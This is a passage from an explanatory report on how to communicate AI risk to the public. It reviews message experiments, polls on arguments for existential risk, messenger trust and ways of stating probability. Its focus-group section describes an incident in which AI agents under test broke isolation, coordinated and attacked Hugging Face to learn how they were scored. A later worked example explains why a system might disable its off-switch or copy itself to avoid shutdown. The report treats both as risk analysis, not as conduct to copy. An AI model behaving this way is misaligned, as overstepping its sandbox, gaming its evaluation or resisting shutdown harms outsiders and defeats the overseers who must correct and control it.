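The test is also a year old, and the danger became easier to picture in 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an apparent exception to their argument, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which moved public opinion on nuclear war although no full nuclear war had happened. They say it succeeded because people had already seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions remembered the bombing of other cities in the Second World War. By the same reasoning, messages about loss of control should work better after a real incident.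 In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Engagious found that focus groups took future dangers more seriously after hearing about it.

Present harms probably still have an advantage. In the October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, about twice as many people saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing as saw a high risk of extinction. The poll measured views of the dangers themselves, though, so it can't show how well messages about them would perform today.

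### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

According to the distraction hypothesis, attention to a speculative catastrophe leaves less attention for harms that are already happening. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk (2026)* treats this as one of three common arguments against the existential-risk perspective. If the hypothesis is correct, even an accurate message about extinction does some damage.

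Hoes and Gilardi tested the hypothesis on individuals in the three experiments described earlier. Through Prolific, they recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and lead texts to read like the *New York Times*.

The researchers used three ratings. Capability was the ambiguous question from the first study, likelihood was the chance of an outcome within ten years, and impact was how significant that outcome would be if it happened. If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who read about existential risk will rate present harms lower than the control group does.

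| Study | Rating of present harms | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

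A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The correction raises each p-value to account for the number of tests. Six of the seven effects are positive, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, but only one of those six is clearly distinguishable from chance.

The fall of 0.42 points in impact is the only sign of distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level and would matter if it were real. But the larger third study repeated the question and found a small, non-significant rise, so the fall was probably due to chance.

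*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats these experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job loss, but they can't rule out a small effect or one that builds up over years of news coverage.

Ratings are also an imperfect measure of attention, because a person can rate both dangers eight out of ten and still have limited time for politics. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rank the dangers as well, which is closer to the choice people face, but their published analysis concentrates on the ratings.

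Critics often worry that institutions will become distracted, which a survey of individuals can't test. Newspapers have limited space, and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)*, a review, accepts the result for individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. To test whether institutions become distracted, researchers would have to track budgets, hearings and news coverage over time.

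### Experiments that vary the article, the date or the victim

Longer messages about everyday harms can shift opinion on policy. In May 2024, American researchers gave everyone in a national online sample a short definition of AI. They randomly assigned some people to also read a mock news article about AI's benefits, others to read one about its risks, and a control group to read nothing more. Both articles ran to about 400 words and covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. The analysis included 829 people who read about benefits, 877 who read about risks and 1,330 in the control group.

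On seven-point scales, the article about risks made people's expectations of AI's effects on daily life 0.80 points more negative, while the article about benefits made them only 0.40 points more positive. Reading about risks also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while reading about benefits did not reduce it. One drawback was that people who read about risks became 0.22 points less confident that science can solve problems without creating new ones.

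These effects may be somewhat inaccurate because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, while people in the control group had no article to skip. The remaining readers may have been more attentive than the control group, which could explain part of the difference. More importantly for the choice of danger, the experiment compared risks with benefits and had no group that read mainly about extinction.

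An earlier experiment, by Bingaman and colleagues in 2021, tested a one-sentence warning that AI brings dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among people who saw the warning and 58% among those who saw no message. The two experiments don't show that everyday harms persuade better, because the 400-word article on everyday harms and this single sentence differ in much more than their subject.

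Trippenbach and colleagues think present harms work partly because they feel immediate. Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, tested immediacy separately in March 2024. They told different groups that AI capable of threatening jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. People who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was distant, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. But Choi found in 2023 that presenting AI's effects as near increased perceived risk, so the evidence on timing is mixed. Communicators can't assume that presenting a danger as near will make people care about it, and they certainly shouldn't choose an early date for that reason.

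A catastrophe can also be described concretely. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which stories about harm from AI raised concern more when they had an identifiable victim. The most compelling story was about one victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. The paper attributes this effect to vividness, which is plausible but less certain than the effect itself, because people who were already more worried may have found the stories more vivid. A first-person story about a chatbot did badly in the Seismic test, so telling a story is not enough. Still, the nerve agent result suggests that extinction may have scored low in MaxDiff partly because people usually describe it abstractly.

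### Which outcome each experiment measured

The MaxDiff test and the Zurich experiments measured different outcomes, so their findings about extinction can both be true. Trippenbach and colleagues showed that people found messages about extinction less compelling than messages about jobs. Hoes and Gilardi showed that headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Jobs are a familiar worry, so a message about them may seem compelling while changing few minds, whereas an unfamiliar danger leaves more room for beliefs to change. The results also agree on people's starting point, since participants in the Zurich experiments rated present harms as more likely than existential risks whichever headlines they had read.

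None of these experiments tests the claim that matters most to campaigners, that talking about jobs or children produces more political action than talking about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi included questions about supporting and signing a petition in their first study, but their published article doesn't compare the themes on those outcomes. A proper test would randomly assign people to receive a message about jobs, children, weapons or loss of control, or no message, then ask everyone to sign the same real petition. The petition must be the same because a law on children's chatbots may attract more signatures than a limit on training powerful models, regardless of the message.

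Until someone runs that test, the choice should depend mainly on what the communicator wants people to understand or support. Children are the obvious subject for a campaign about chatbot safety rules, and the MaxDiff result gives modest support for that choice. An explainer about loss of control has to discuss it, so a low ranking is a reason to find a more concrete example rather than another subject. Switching to weapons has a drawback, even though they scored better and Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people misusing AI than about autonomous agents. Readers who learn only about weapons may reasonably conclude that the solution is to keep AI away from terrorists, which would do nothing about a system that its own developers can't control.

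## Choosing arguments, experts and incidents as support

Once communicators have chosen a danger, they need to give readers a reason to believe in it. Someone explaining loss of control could argue that developers don't fully understand the systems they build, cite a scientist who is worried, or describe a case in which AI agents escaped from a test. Many explainers do all three. But an argument persuades only readers who can follow it, an expert only those who trust the expert, and an incident only those who accept it as evidence about a much larger danger.

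### The AI Impacts polls

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts tested arguments for existential risk from AI on the American public. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 people in total, with 500 in the main one. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, and rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5. Finally, they gave their probability again.

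One of the eleven arguments was a control. The polls introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out each argument in a few steps. The second-species argument, for example, is that humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, so if AI systems become better than people at both, they will dominate people in the same way. The catastrophic-tools argument is that some other technologies could threaten humanity if people developed them, and that AI will speed up that work and give more people access to the results. This argument applies even if AI has no aims of its own.

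| Argument | In plain words | Effect on stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI may let a few people impose a future that most others would consider a catastrophe | Top group |
| Catastrophic tools | AI will help people develop and obtain other dangerous technologies | Top group |
| Speed | Events may move too fast for people to make real choices | Top group |
| Second species | AI will dominate humans as humans dominate other animals | Middle group |
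| Competent non-aligned agents | Very capable systems will pursue goals that conflict with human welfare | Middle group |
| Inferiority | People will hand over most decisions to AI because it decides better | Middle group |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers don't understand the mechanisms inside their systems | Low |
| Large impacts | AI will change the world greatly, and great changes bring great risks | Low |
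| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify the kind of competition that leaves everyone worse off | Low |
| Music (control) | AI may contribute substantially to music production | Third lowest |
| Expert opinion | Relevant experts give extinction or disempowerment a substantial probability | Lowest |

In the main poll, about 65% of people kept the same answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rise across the ten real arguments was about 1.3 percentage points, which is small next to the average stated probability of 24% (median 11%).

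AI Impacts calls the work "small and scrappy" and warns that it involved no careful analysis or error checking. If the main poll divided people evenly, only about 45 read each argument. At the overall rates, nine would have raised their answer and seven lowered it, so a few different answers could reorder the table.

The way people entered their answers also affected the results. People who used a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to return a slider to exactly the same place. Some of the changes therefore had nothing to do with the arguments.

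The ranking does fit one other result, Quinnipiac's finding that respondents worried more about people using AI to cause harm than about autonomous agents. The arguments in the top group describe familiar human processes getting out of control, while most of those in the middle group treat AI as a new and dangerous agent. A writer explaining loss of control could try the speed argument, which did well and is still about people losing control. The human non-alignment argument would be a poor substitute, because its danger comes from people who do control AI.

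### What the music argument shows

People rated the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven. AI Impacts considers this evidence against the idea that the public can tell a real argument from noise.

A kinder explanation is that people rated how believable a claim was, whether or not they thought it had anything to do with extinction. The claim that AI will contribute to music production, for example, is easy to believe. Participants were asked how compelling the argument was, but not what it was compelling evidence for. Either way, communicators shouldn't choose arguments by these ratings. All eleven averages fell between 2 and 3, and one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 while cutting their stated probability from 26% to 0%.

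The changes in stated probability are a little more encouraging, as eight of the ten real arguments did better than the music argument. A small real effect would produce roughly this result, though with groups this small it could also be luck. To find how much of the average rise of 1.3 points came from the arguments, researchers would have to subtract the average change among people who read about music.

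### Why expert opinion came last

Expert opinion did worse than an argument about music. This is surprising because campaigners often cite experts who share their concerns, as CAIS did with the list of signatories to its statement.

The most likely reason is the number in the argument. According to a reader's comment on AI Impacts' post, the argument was that experts give extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%". At least half of the participants gave 11% or more. Someone who starts at 20% and fully trusts experts has good reason to lower her estimate when she learns that they say 5%. Some of those who lowered their answers may have done so because they believed the experts, so the poll doesn't show that people ignore experts.

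This result is awkward for a campaign because an accurate statement of expert opinion could make much of the public less worried, though that can count as a success for an explainer. Campaigners could avoid the problem by quoting only the most alarmed experts, but that would mislead readers about how widely expert opinions differ. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, estimates a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, while Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers the probability effectively zero.

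Surveys of experts are fairer than a single quotation, but they also have weaknesses. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part in an AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, the survey's lead researcher, replies that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. The survey is good evidence of what researchers believe, but much weaker evidence of what will happen. In its list of arguments, AI Impacts concedes that most of the relevant groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting, and that it knows of none that has shown skill at predicting speculative events more than five years ahead.

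A writer can cite expert opinion without overstating it by saying that many people who study or build AI take the danger seriously, that others reject it, and that nobody has a track record of predicting events like this. This gives newcomers a reason to keep reading, but it can't replace an explanation of why some experts are worried.

### Objections with and without answers

AI Impacts sometimes listed counterarguments under an argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their stated probability, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. After AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, more people raised their probability than lowered it. AI Impacts did not randomly assign the counterarguments, so people in different rounds may have differed in other ways, but the reversal is large enough to take seriously.

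The counterarguments came without replies. Under the second-species argument, for example, AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. A defender could answer that elephants don't compete with beetles for much, whereas AI systems might compete with people for land and energy. Readers who see only the objection have to think of that answer themselves, and few will do so during an online survey.

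Research on other subjects suggests that the missing replies mattered. A one-sided message gives only the case for its conclusion, while a two-sided message also mentions objections, which it may or may not refute. Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, each found that two-sided messages persuaded people more than one-sided messages when they refuted the objections, and less when they left them unanswered. One of the analyses also found that refuting objections made messages outside advertising more credible.

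A communicator addressing a mixed audience probably doesn't need one version with refutation for sceptics and another without it for people who already agree. One of the meta-analyses tested for a difference in how refutation affects these two groups, but its results did not fit the theory that predicted one.

None of these effects is likely to be large. The review of message design mentioned earlier covered 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including whether to mention objections, and found a typical correlation of about 0.10 between the version people saw and how far it persuaded them. If persuasion follows a bell curve, a random reader of the better version would be more persuaded than a random reader of the other about 56% of the time. Two-sided messages may have a larger effect when the subject is as unfamiliar as extinction from AI, but no one has shown this.

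The Harvard event was a refutational message, since Soares answered objections after making his case. Stated probabilities rose far more there than in the AI Impacts polls, but the two differ too much for a fair comparison, and neither shows what the same case would have achieved without the answers to objections.

Communicators should address the objections their readers are likely to hold. AI Impacts' counterarguments are mostly ones specialists would raise, and none concerns competing priorities, the most common objection Rethink Priorities collected. An explainer that spends two paragraphs on a specialist objection may give readers a doubt they never had without addressing the one they do have.

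Some objections have no good answer. If a reader says that nobody can reliably forecast events of this kind, a writer can only agree, and add that this makes confident reassurance as hard to justify as confident alarm. Research on two-sided messages suggests that conceding a point without refuting it may make a message somewhat less persuasive. A campaigner may therefore want to omit the point, but omitting it from an explainer will make readers less able to judge the risk.

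### Whom people say they trust

Readers can't check most claims about AI for themselves, so it should matter who makes them. In the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 survey, the sources Americans trusted for guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists, but one in five people trusted nobody.

People also distrust reassurance from those in charge. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reported that in March 2026, 67% of respondents distrusted leaders in government and the technology industry who say that AI will not cause widespread job losses, while 26% trusted them. Fewer respondents (56%) distrusted a promise that AI will create economic gains for everyone, and 36% trusted it.

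People may still accept a warning from the same leaders. An executive who calls their own product dangerous seems to be speaking against their own interests, which may make the claim more believable. But some listeners will think the executive is marketing the product, as about a quarter of respondents did in the Public First poll.

*Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports on surveys of thousands of Americans by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania between 2023 and 2025. People trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they worried that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences. Many people who distrust AI scientists may therefore already accept part of a warning about AI. They might believe a scientist who says that AI is dangerous but distrust one who says that it is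 safe, and a general question about trust can't reveal that difference.

Audiences may be more likely to trust experts who are independent of the industry and the government. Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025) found that 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI, compared with 50% for technology companies and 35% for the federal government. Support for the experts was similar across parties. But Fathom asked who should govern AI, and people can want experts in charge without believing all their predictions.

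Expertise won't settle the matter for everyone. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), Americans think policy debates about AI should focus 57% on science and 42% on the public's values. A scientist can tell an audience how a system behaved in a test, but has no special authority on how much danger people should accept in exchange for better medicine.

### Experiments on messengers

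How much people say they trust a messenger is a poor guide to how much that messenger persuades them, for the same reason that their ratings of a message are a poor guide to its effect. To measure a messenger's effect, researchers have to keep the wording the same and change the name attached to it.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran the closest test on AI, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to read one of four short texts, which described AI as either good or bad for the environment and came from either a scientist or a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

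| Text | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Positive, from a scientist | +20.4 |
| Positive, from a news outlet | +20.7 |
| Negative, from a scientist | −28.4 |
| Negative, from a news outlet | −30.4 |

The content of the text made a large difference, but its source made almost none. Among the many outcomes Brodeur and colleagues measured, the messenger affected only people's preference for refrigerators with AI features. With so many comparisons, that one result could easily be due to chance. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment on home heating, in which the content affected people's choices but the four types of messenger made no difference.

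Messengers may still matter in other cases. The journalists in this experiment were reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority. The claim about energy use was also modest and familiar. People may care much more about who is speaking when the claim is that AI could kill everyone.

Telling people that scientists agree may also have some effect. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific consensus indirectly increased support for AI research. The messages made people think that more scientists agreed, which made their beliefs about AI more favourable and gave them more hope. However, these messages were about AI's benefits, and there is no similar consensus on how likely a catastrophe is. A communicator using the same method to convey catastrophic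 risk would need a narrower claim on which researchers agree.

Other studies that appear to compare messengers don't isolate their effect. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and showed them quotations from five public figures without naming the speakers. Sixty per cent agreed with a statement by Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI should cultivate moral discernment. Forty-four per cent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against working people, and 32% with the investor Marc Andreessen, who called developing AI a moral obligation. Because respondents didn't know who was speaking, the Pope's lead shows that his statement, which almost anyone could agree with, was popular, but not whether his name would help or hurt.

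Studies that show audiences who is speaking often vary the message too. *Paper Summary*, an account of research with American and Dutch audiences, lists videos featuring Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking alongside articles from Salon and Vox. If the Hawking video did better than an article, the cause could be Hawking, the format or the argument. The speaker's effect is also unclear in a poll of Republican voters promoted by ARI, an advocacy group. ARI presents the results as showing that these voters agree with Donald Trump's statements on AI safeguards, but they may have held the same views before he spoke.

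There seems to be no published experiment comparing how people respond to the same warning about catastrophic AI risk when it comes from an executive, a former employee, a religious leader and a politician. Researchers could run one cheaply by writing one paragraph, attaching a different name to it for each group, including a version with no name, and comparing the results among conservatives and liberals.

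Communicators have done little to prepare messengers outside the field either. *Messages, frames and messengers*, by a charity communications worker with a background in climate campaigns, describes a 2026 search that found no organisation training trusted people, such as doctors and faith leaders, to talk to sceptical adults about AI. Climate Outreach, a British charity, has done this for climate change. The idea is reasonable, but an experiment should first test whether the choice of messenger makes a difference, because training hundreds of doctors would achieve little if their names mattered as little as the scientists' did.

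### Replacing executives with an incident

The best evidence that the choice between experts and incidents matters comes from two rounds of focus groups. The research firm Engagious ran them on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026, dial-testing messages about AI risk with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a four-part sequence that worked with all four audiences.

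The message begins with problems people already recognise, such as jobs, data centers, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then moves to an emerging problem, the Hugging Face incident, and then to catastrophic dangers, including people using AI to gain control over others and AI threatening humans on its own. It ends with specific government measures, such as safety tests by the Department of Energy and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis.

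The July version had no incident. To make the future dangers believable, it cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

More was known about the attack on Hugging Face by the August groups, and Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of it. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

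This is plausible, because a sceptic can dismiss Altman's warning as marketing more easily than a break-in that happened to a real company. The incident also counters one of the objections Rethink Priorities collected, that AI does only what people program it to do.

However, the two rounds can't show how much of the change was due to the incident. Engagious rewrote other parts of the script at the same time. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants had not found compelling, with a claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also added an acknowledgement that the danger sounds like science fiction, which may have prevented some sceptics' objections. Participants responded by mentioning *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The news also changed between July and August.

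Members of a focus group also hear each other's comments, so one horrified person can influence the rest, and the people who attend don't represent the country. In its summary, Engagious doesn't state how many people took part or how far the dials moved, so readers can't tell how large a "sizable" change was or how many people it describes. Engagious also doesn't state who paid for the research. The results are a good source of ideas for a randomised survey experiment, which could show conservatives and liberals the executives' warnings, the incident, both or neither.

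In the July results, participants also supported all six policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If that holds more widely, a campaign for those policies may not need to convince anyone that a catastrophe is possible, though an explainer about catastrophic risk still has to make the danger believable.

Engagious also tested an optimistic script that promised rapid progress in health, food production and the economy, and participants did not believe many of its claims. Their disbelief is only weak evidence that the warning would hold up in a real debate. A skilled opponent would more likely attack the warning's weakest step, the move from a break-in at one company to a threat to humanity.

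### Describing an incident accurately

The Hugging Face incident supports a weaker claim than its place in the script suggests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). During a test of hacking ability, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test was scoring them.

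This is good evidence that AI agents pursuing a goal can coordinate and harm outsiders in ways their developers did not intend. It isn't evidence that the agents wanted to hurt anyone or could have caused a catastrophe. Saying that AI "tried to take over" a company would mislead readers and make it easy for sceptics to discredit the rest of the explainer.

METR published its findings on 26 August, after the last focus group, so participants heard an account of the incident without those findings. Early accounts of an incident are often incomplete, and anyone using one should check for later investigations before publishing.

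Hypothetical incidents can raise concern too. The nerve agent story that did best in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* was hypothetical, while the others came from news reports. Its subject may explain its success, since a nerve agent is more frightening than a biased facial recognition system. Still, the result suggests that Engagious' participants may have needed a clear picture of the danger as much as proof that something had happened. The study also warns that vividness can go too far, and suggests that the television series *Chernobyl* may have done so in shaping views of nuclear power.

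A real incident is useful because readers can check it, but the writer still needs an argument to connect it to a catastrophe. For example, the writer might argue that the agents attacked a company to learn about a test score, that future systems will probably be more capable and have access to more important computers, and that those systems could do far more damage while pursuing an equally ordinary goal. Readers can accept the first step and dispute the others, for instance by arguing that developers will learn from the attack and build better barriers.

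Experts are useful here for confirming what happened, a more limited role than the July script gave them. Few readers can examine the records of 1,200 AI agents, but METR could, so citing it gives readers a reason to believe the account without having to accept anyone's prediction about extinction. It is unknown whether conservatives who rejected Altman's warnings would trust an outside investigator more, but Fathom found that support for independent experts was similar across parties, which gives some reason to try.

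## Writing the explanation and stating how likely the risk is

Writers who know a subject well tend to skip steps without noticing, because they fill the gaps from memory. Newcomers can't do this, so they may lose the thread or accept a conclusion they don't understand. A fixed procedure makes the gaps easier to find:

1. Fix one claim, written as a sentence that a reader could deny.
2. List the steps that lead to it, including any that seem too obvious to mention.
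3. Mark each step as observed or inferred. An observed step has a record that readers could look up.
4. Ask a few people from the audience which step they doubt, and why.
5. Find one concrete case for each step.
6. Give the draft to a specialist and a layperson.

The specialist should look for sentences that are false or too strong, but will probably not notice a missing step. The layperson should read the draft and then explain the argument from memory, which is a better test than asking whether the text was clear. No experiment seems to have tested the whole procedure, so the only case for it is that each step prevents a common mistake.

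### A worked example

One argument for loss of control is that a capable system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off. That is a weaker claim than saying the system will resist, and much weaker than saying it will succeed.

| Step | Status | Likely doubt | Concrete case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies give AI systems long tasks and let them choose the means | Observed | AI only answers questions | A shop has a system negotiate with suppliers for a month |
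| A system that is off makes no progress on its task | True by definition | Hardly any | After a shutdown in week two, it wins no more discounts |
| If only results count, plans that prevent a shutdown score better | Inferred | Machines have no wish to live | A copy on another computer could go on negotiating |
| Training may fail to make very capable systems accept a shutdown | Disputed | Developers will program them to obey | A system stops on command in every test, then meets a situation that no test covered |

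A little arithmetic makes the third step clearer. Suppose the system has a 90% chance of meeting its savings target if it keeps running and no chance if the owner switches it off, which the owner has a 20% chance of doing. Leaving the switch alone gives a 72% chance of success (0.8 × 0.9). Disabling it, if that always works, gives 90%. In general:

gain from disabling the switch = q × s

Here q is the chance of a shutdown and s is the chance of success without one. The gain is positive whatever the goal is, as long as a shutdown is possible and would prevent success. So the argument applies even if the system's aim isn't strange or hostile.

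By the same sum, the argument fails if the penalty for tampering with the switch is worth more than 18 percentage points of success, because leaving the switch alone is then the better plan. So the main disagreement is about the fourth step, whether developers can make such a penalty work reliably in systems far more capable than today's.

Experts are divided on the fourth step. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. Of these, 35% agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, and 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, so the percentages are rough, but a writer shouldn't present the fourth step as settled.

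### Three versions of the same argument

A specialist might write:

> Almost any goal will lead a sufficiently capable AI to try to keep itself running, because it usually can't achieve the goal if it is shut down. So it won't, by default, let people correct it or turn it off.

A misleading popular version might be:

> Soon AI will act to keep itself running. It will then fight anyone who tries to shut it down, and nobody will be able to stop it.

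A sound plain version takes more words:

> Companies already give AI systems long tasks and let the systems decide how to do them. A shop might ask one to spend a month negotiating lower prices with its suppliers, and judge it only by the savings. If the owner switched it off after two weeks, the savings would stop growing. A system that plans far enough ahead could work out that it would save more by avoiding the shutdown, perhaps by copying itself to another computer. It could do this without fearing death or hating the owner. Developers try to train systems to accept being switched off, but experts disagree about whether this will work on systems far more capable than today's.

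The specialist version uses three terms that most readers won't know. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to adopt some of the same subgoals, which the plain version explains with the shop example instead of the term. A terminal goal is what a system is ultimately trying to achieve, and the plain version expresses it as "judges it only by the savings". Corrigibility is a system's tendency to let people correct it or shut it down, and "accept being switched off" is close enough. The plain version also changes "will adopt" to "could work out", because the steps show that the system would have a reason to resist but don't show that it will.

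The popular version has more serious problems. "Want to live" replaces a calculation with a feeling, so readers who think machines have no feelings will reject an argument that doesn't depend on machines having them. "Soon" adds a forecast that none of the four steps supports. "Nobody will be able to stop it" is a separate claim and would need its own steps about what the system could do and how people would respond.

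Published texts often compress this reasoning too much. Field surveyed experts on whether self-preservation drives will "spontaneously emerge". "Spontaneously" suggests an instinct that appears from nowhere, and some experts may have disagreed with that rather than with the argument about planning. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) includes a survey question on whether humans may become unable to turn off advanced AI. The question is fair for a survey, but an explainer that said only this much would leave out why a system might resist being turned off.

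*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes two well-known passages that apply the same reasoning to resources instead of shutdown. Sam Altman wrote that a dangerous machine probably "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and would wipe people out while pursuing another goal. This answers readers who imagine a hateful machine, and he includes the necessary explanation that most goals could make use of resources people are using. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that human beings consist of useful resources, "such as conveniently located atoms". The phrase is memorable, but newcomers may picture a machine dismantling people and miss his more plausible point, that people need many other resources to survive. Neither quotation explains how a system would get control of those resources, which a sceptic would probably ask first.

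### Why words for probability mislead

Readers who follow the argument will want to know how likely the outcome is. Words such as "unlikely" feel natural and avoid false precision, but different people take them to mean very different probabilities.

The best evidence on how people read probability words comes from studies of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives these words fixed meanings. "Very unlikely", for example, means a probability below 10%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study in which almost 11,000 people in 25 samples read eight IPCC sentences and estimated the probabilities. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The public's average reading of "very unlikely" was 41%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing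 Us About Global Warming* (2014).

Putting a number beside a probability word helped readers interpret it as intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of interpretations matched the IPCC's meaning without numbers and 40% matched with them. The number should be in the sentence itself, because the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that giving readers a separate conversion table reduced the mismatch only slightly.

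Professionals don't agree on the words either. In the US intelligence guidelines used in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, a range that extends well above the IPCC's limit. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* found that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, possibly because a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche already seems high to them. Words for extinction risk probably have the same problem. A writer may call a 5% risk "serious" because the outcome would be so bad, and a reader may take the word to mean that the outcome is likely.

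Negative words such as "unlikely" can also make people think that fewer scientists agree with a forecast. In one of the eight experiments in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues gave 802 British adults different versions of a forecast about global warming reaching 3 °C. People who read that this was "unlikely" thought that 42 out of 100 climate scientists would agree, compared with 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". The last two versions also directed people's attention to the possibility that the warming would happen.

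For a 5% estimate, "a small chance of extinction" may therefore keep readers' attention on the danger better than "extinction is unlikely". But the first phrase could lead readers to think, wrongly, that experts agree about AI. Juanchich and colleagues also found weaker effects when a forecast exceeded what people already expected, so the choice of phrase may matter less for an outcome as extreme as extinction.

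### Frequencies and ranges

A natural frequency gives a probability as a count, such as 5 in 100. It suits events that happen repeatedly, like avalanches on similar slopes. Advanced AI will arrive only once, so the count has to refer to something less obvious, a set of forecasts about different events. If a good forecaster gave each of a hundred events a 5% chance, about five of them would happen.

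The format of a question can change people's answers enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions, asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. Their median answer was about 5%. The institute later asked the same group to complete "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and the median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. The new question changed both the format and the comparisons people had in mind, so the examples may explain much of the fall. In a discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute suggested that experts were probably less affected, since most already had considered views.

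A communicator could use this result to make a risk look larger or smaller. It is fairer to give both forms once ("5%, or 1 in 20") and then keep to one.

Writers sometimes leave out a range because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, some people read only that about 1.48 million people in Britain were unemployed. Others also saw a minimum and a maximum, or a sentence saying the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

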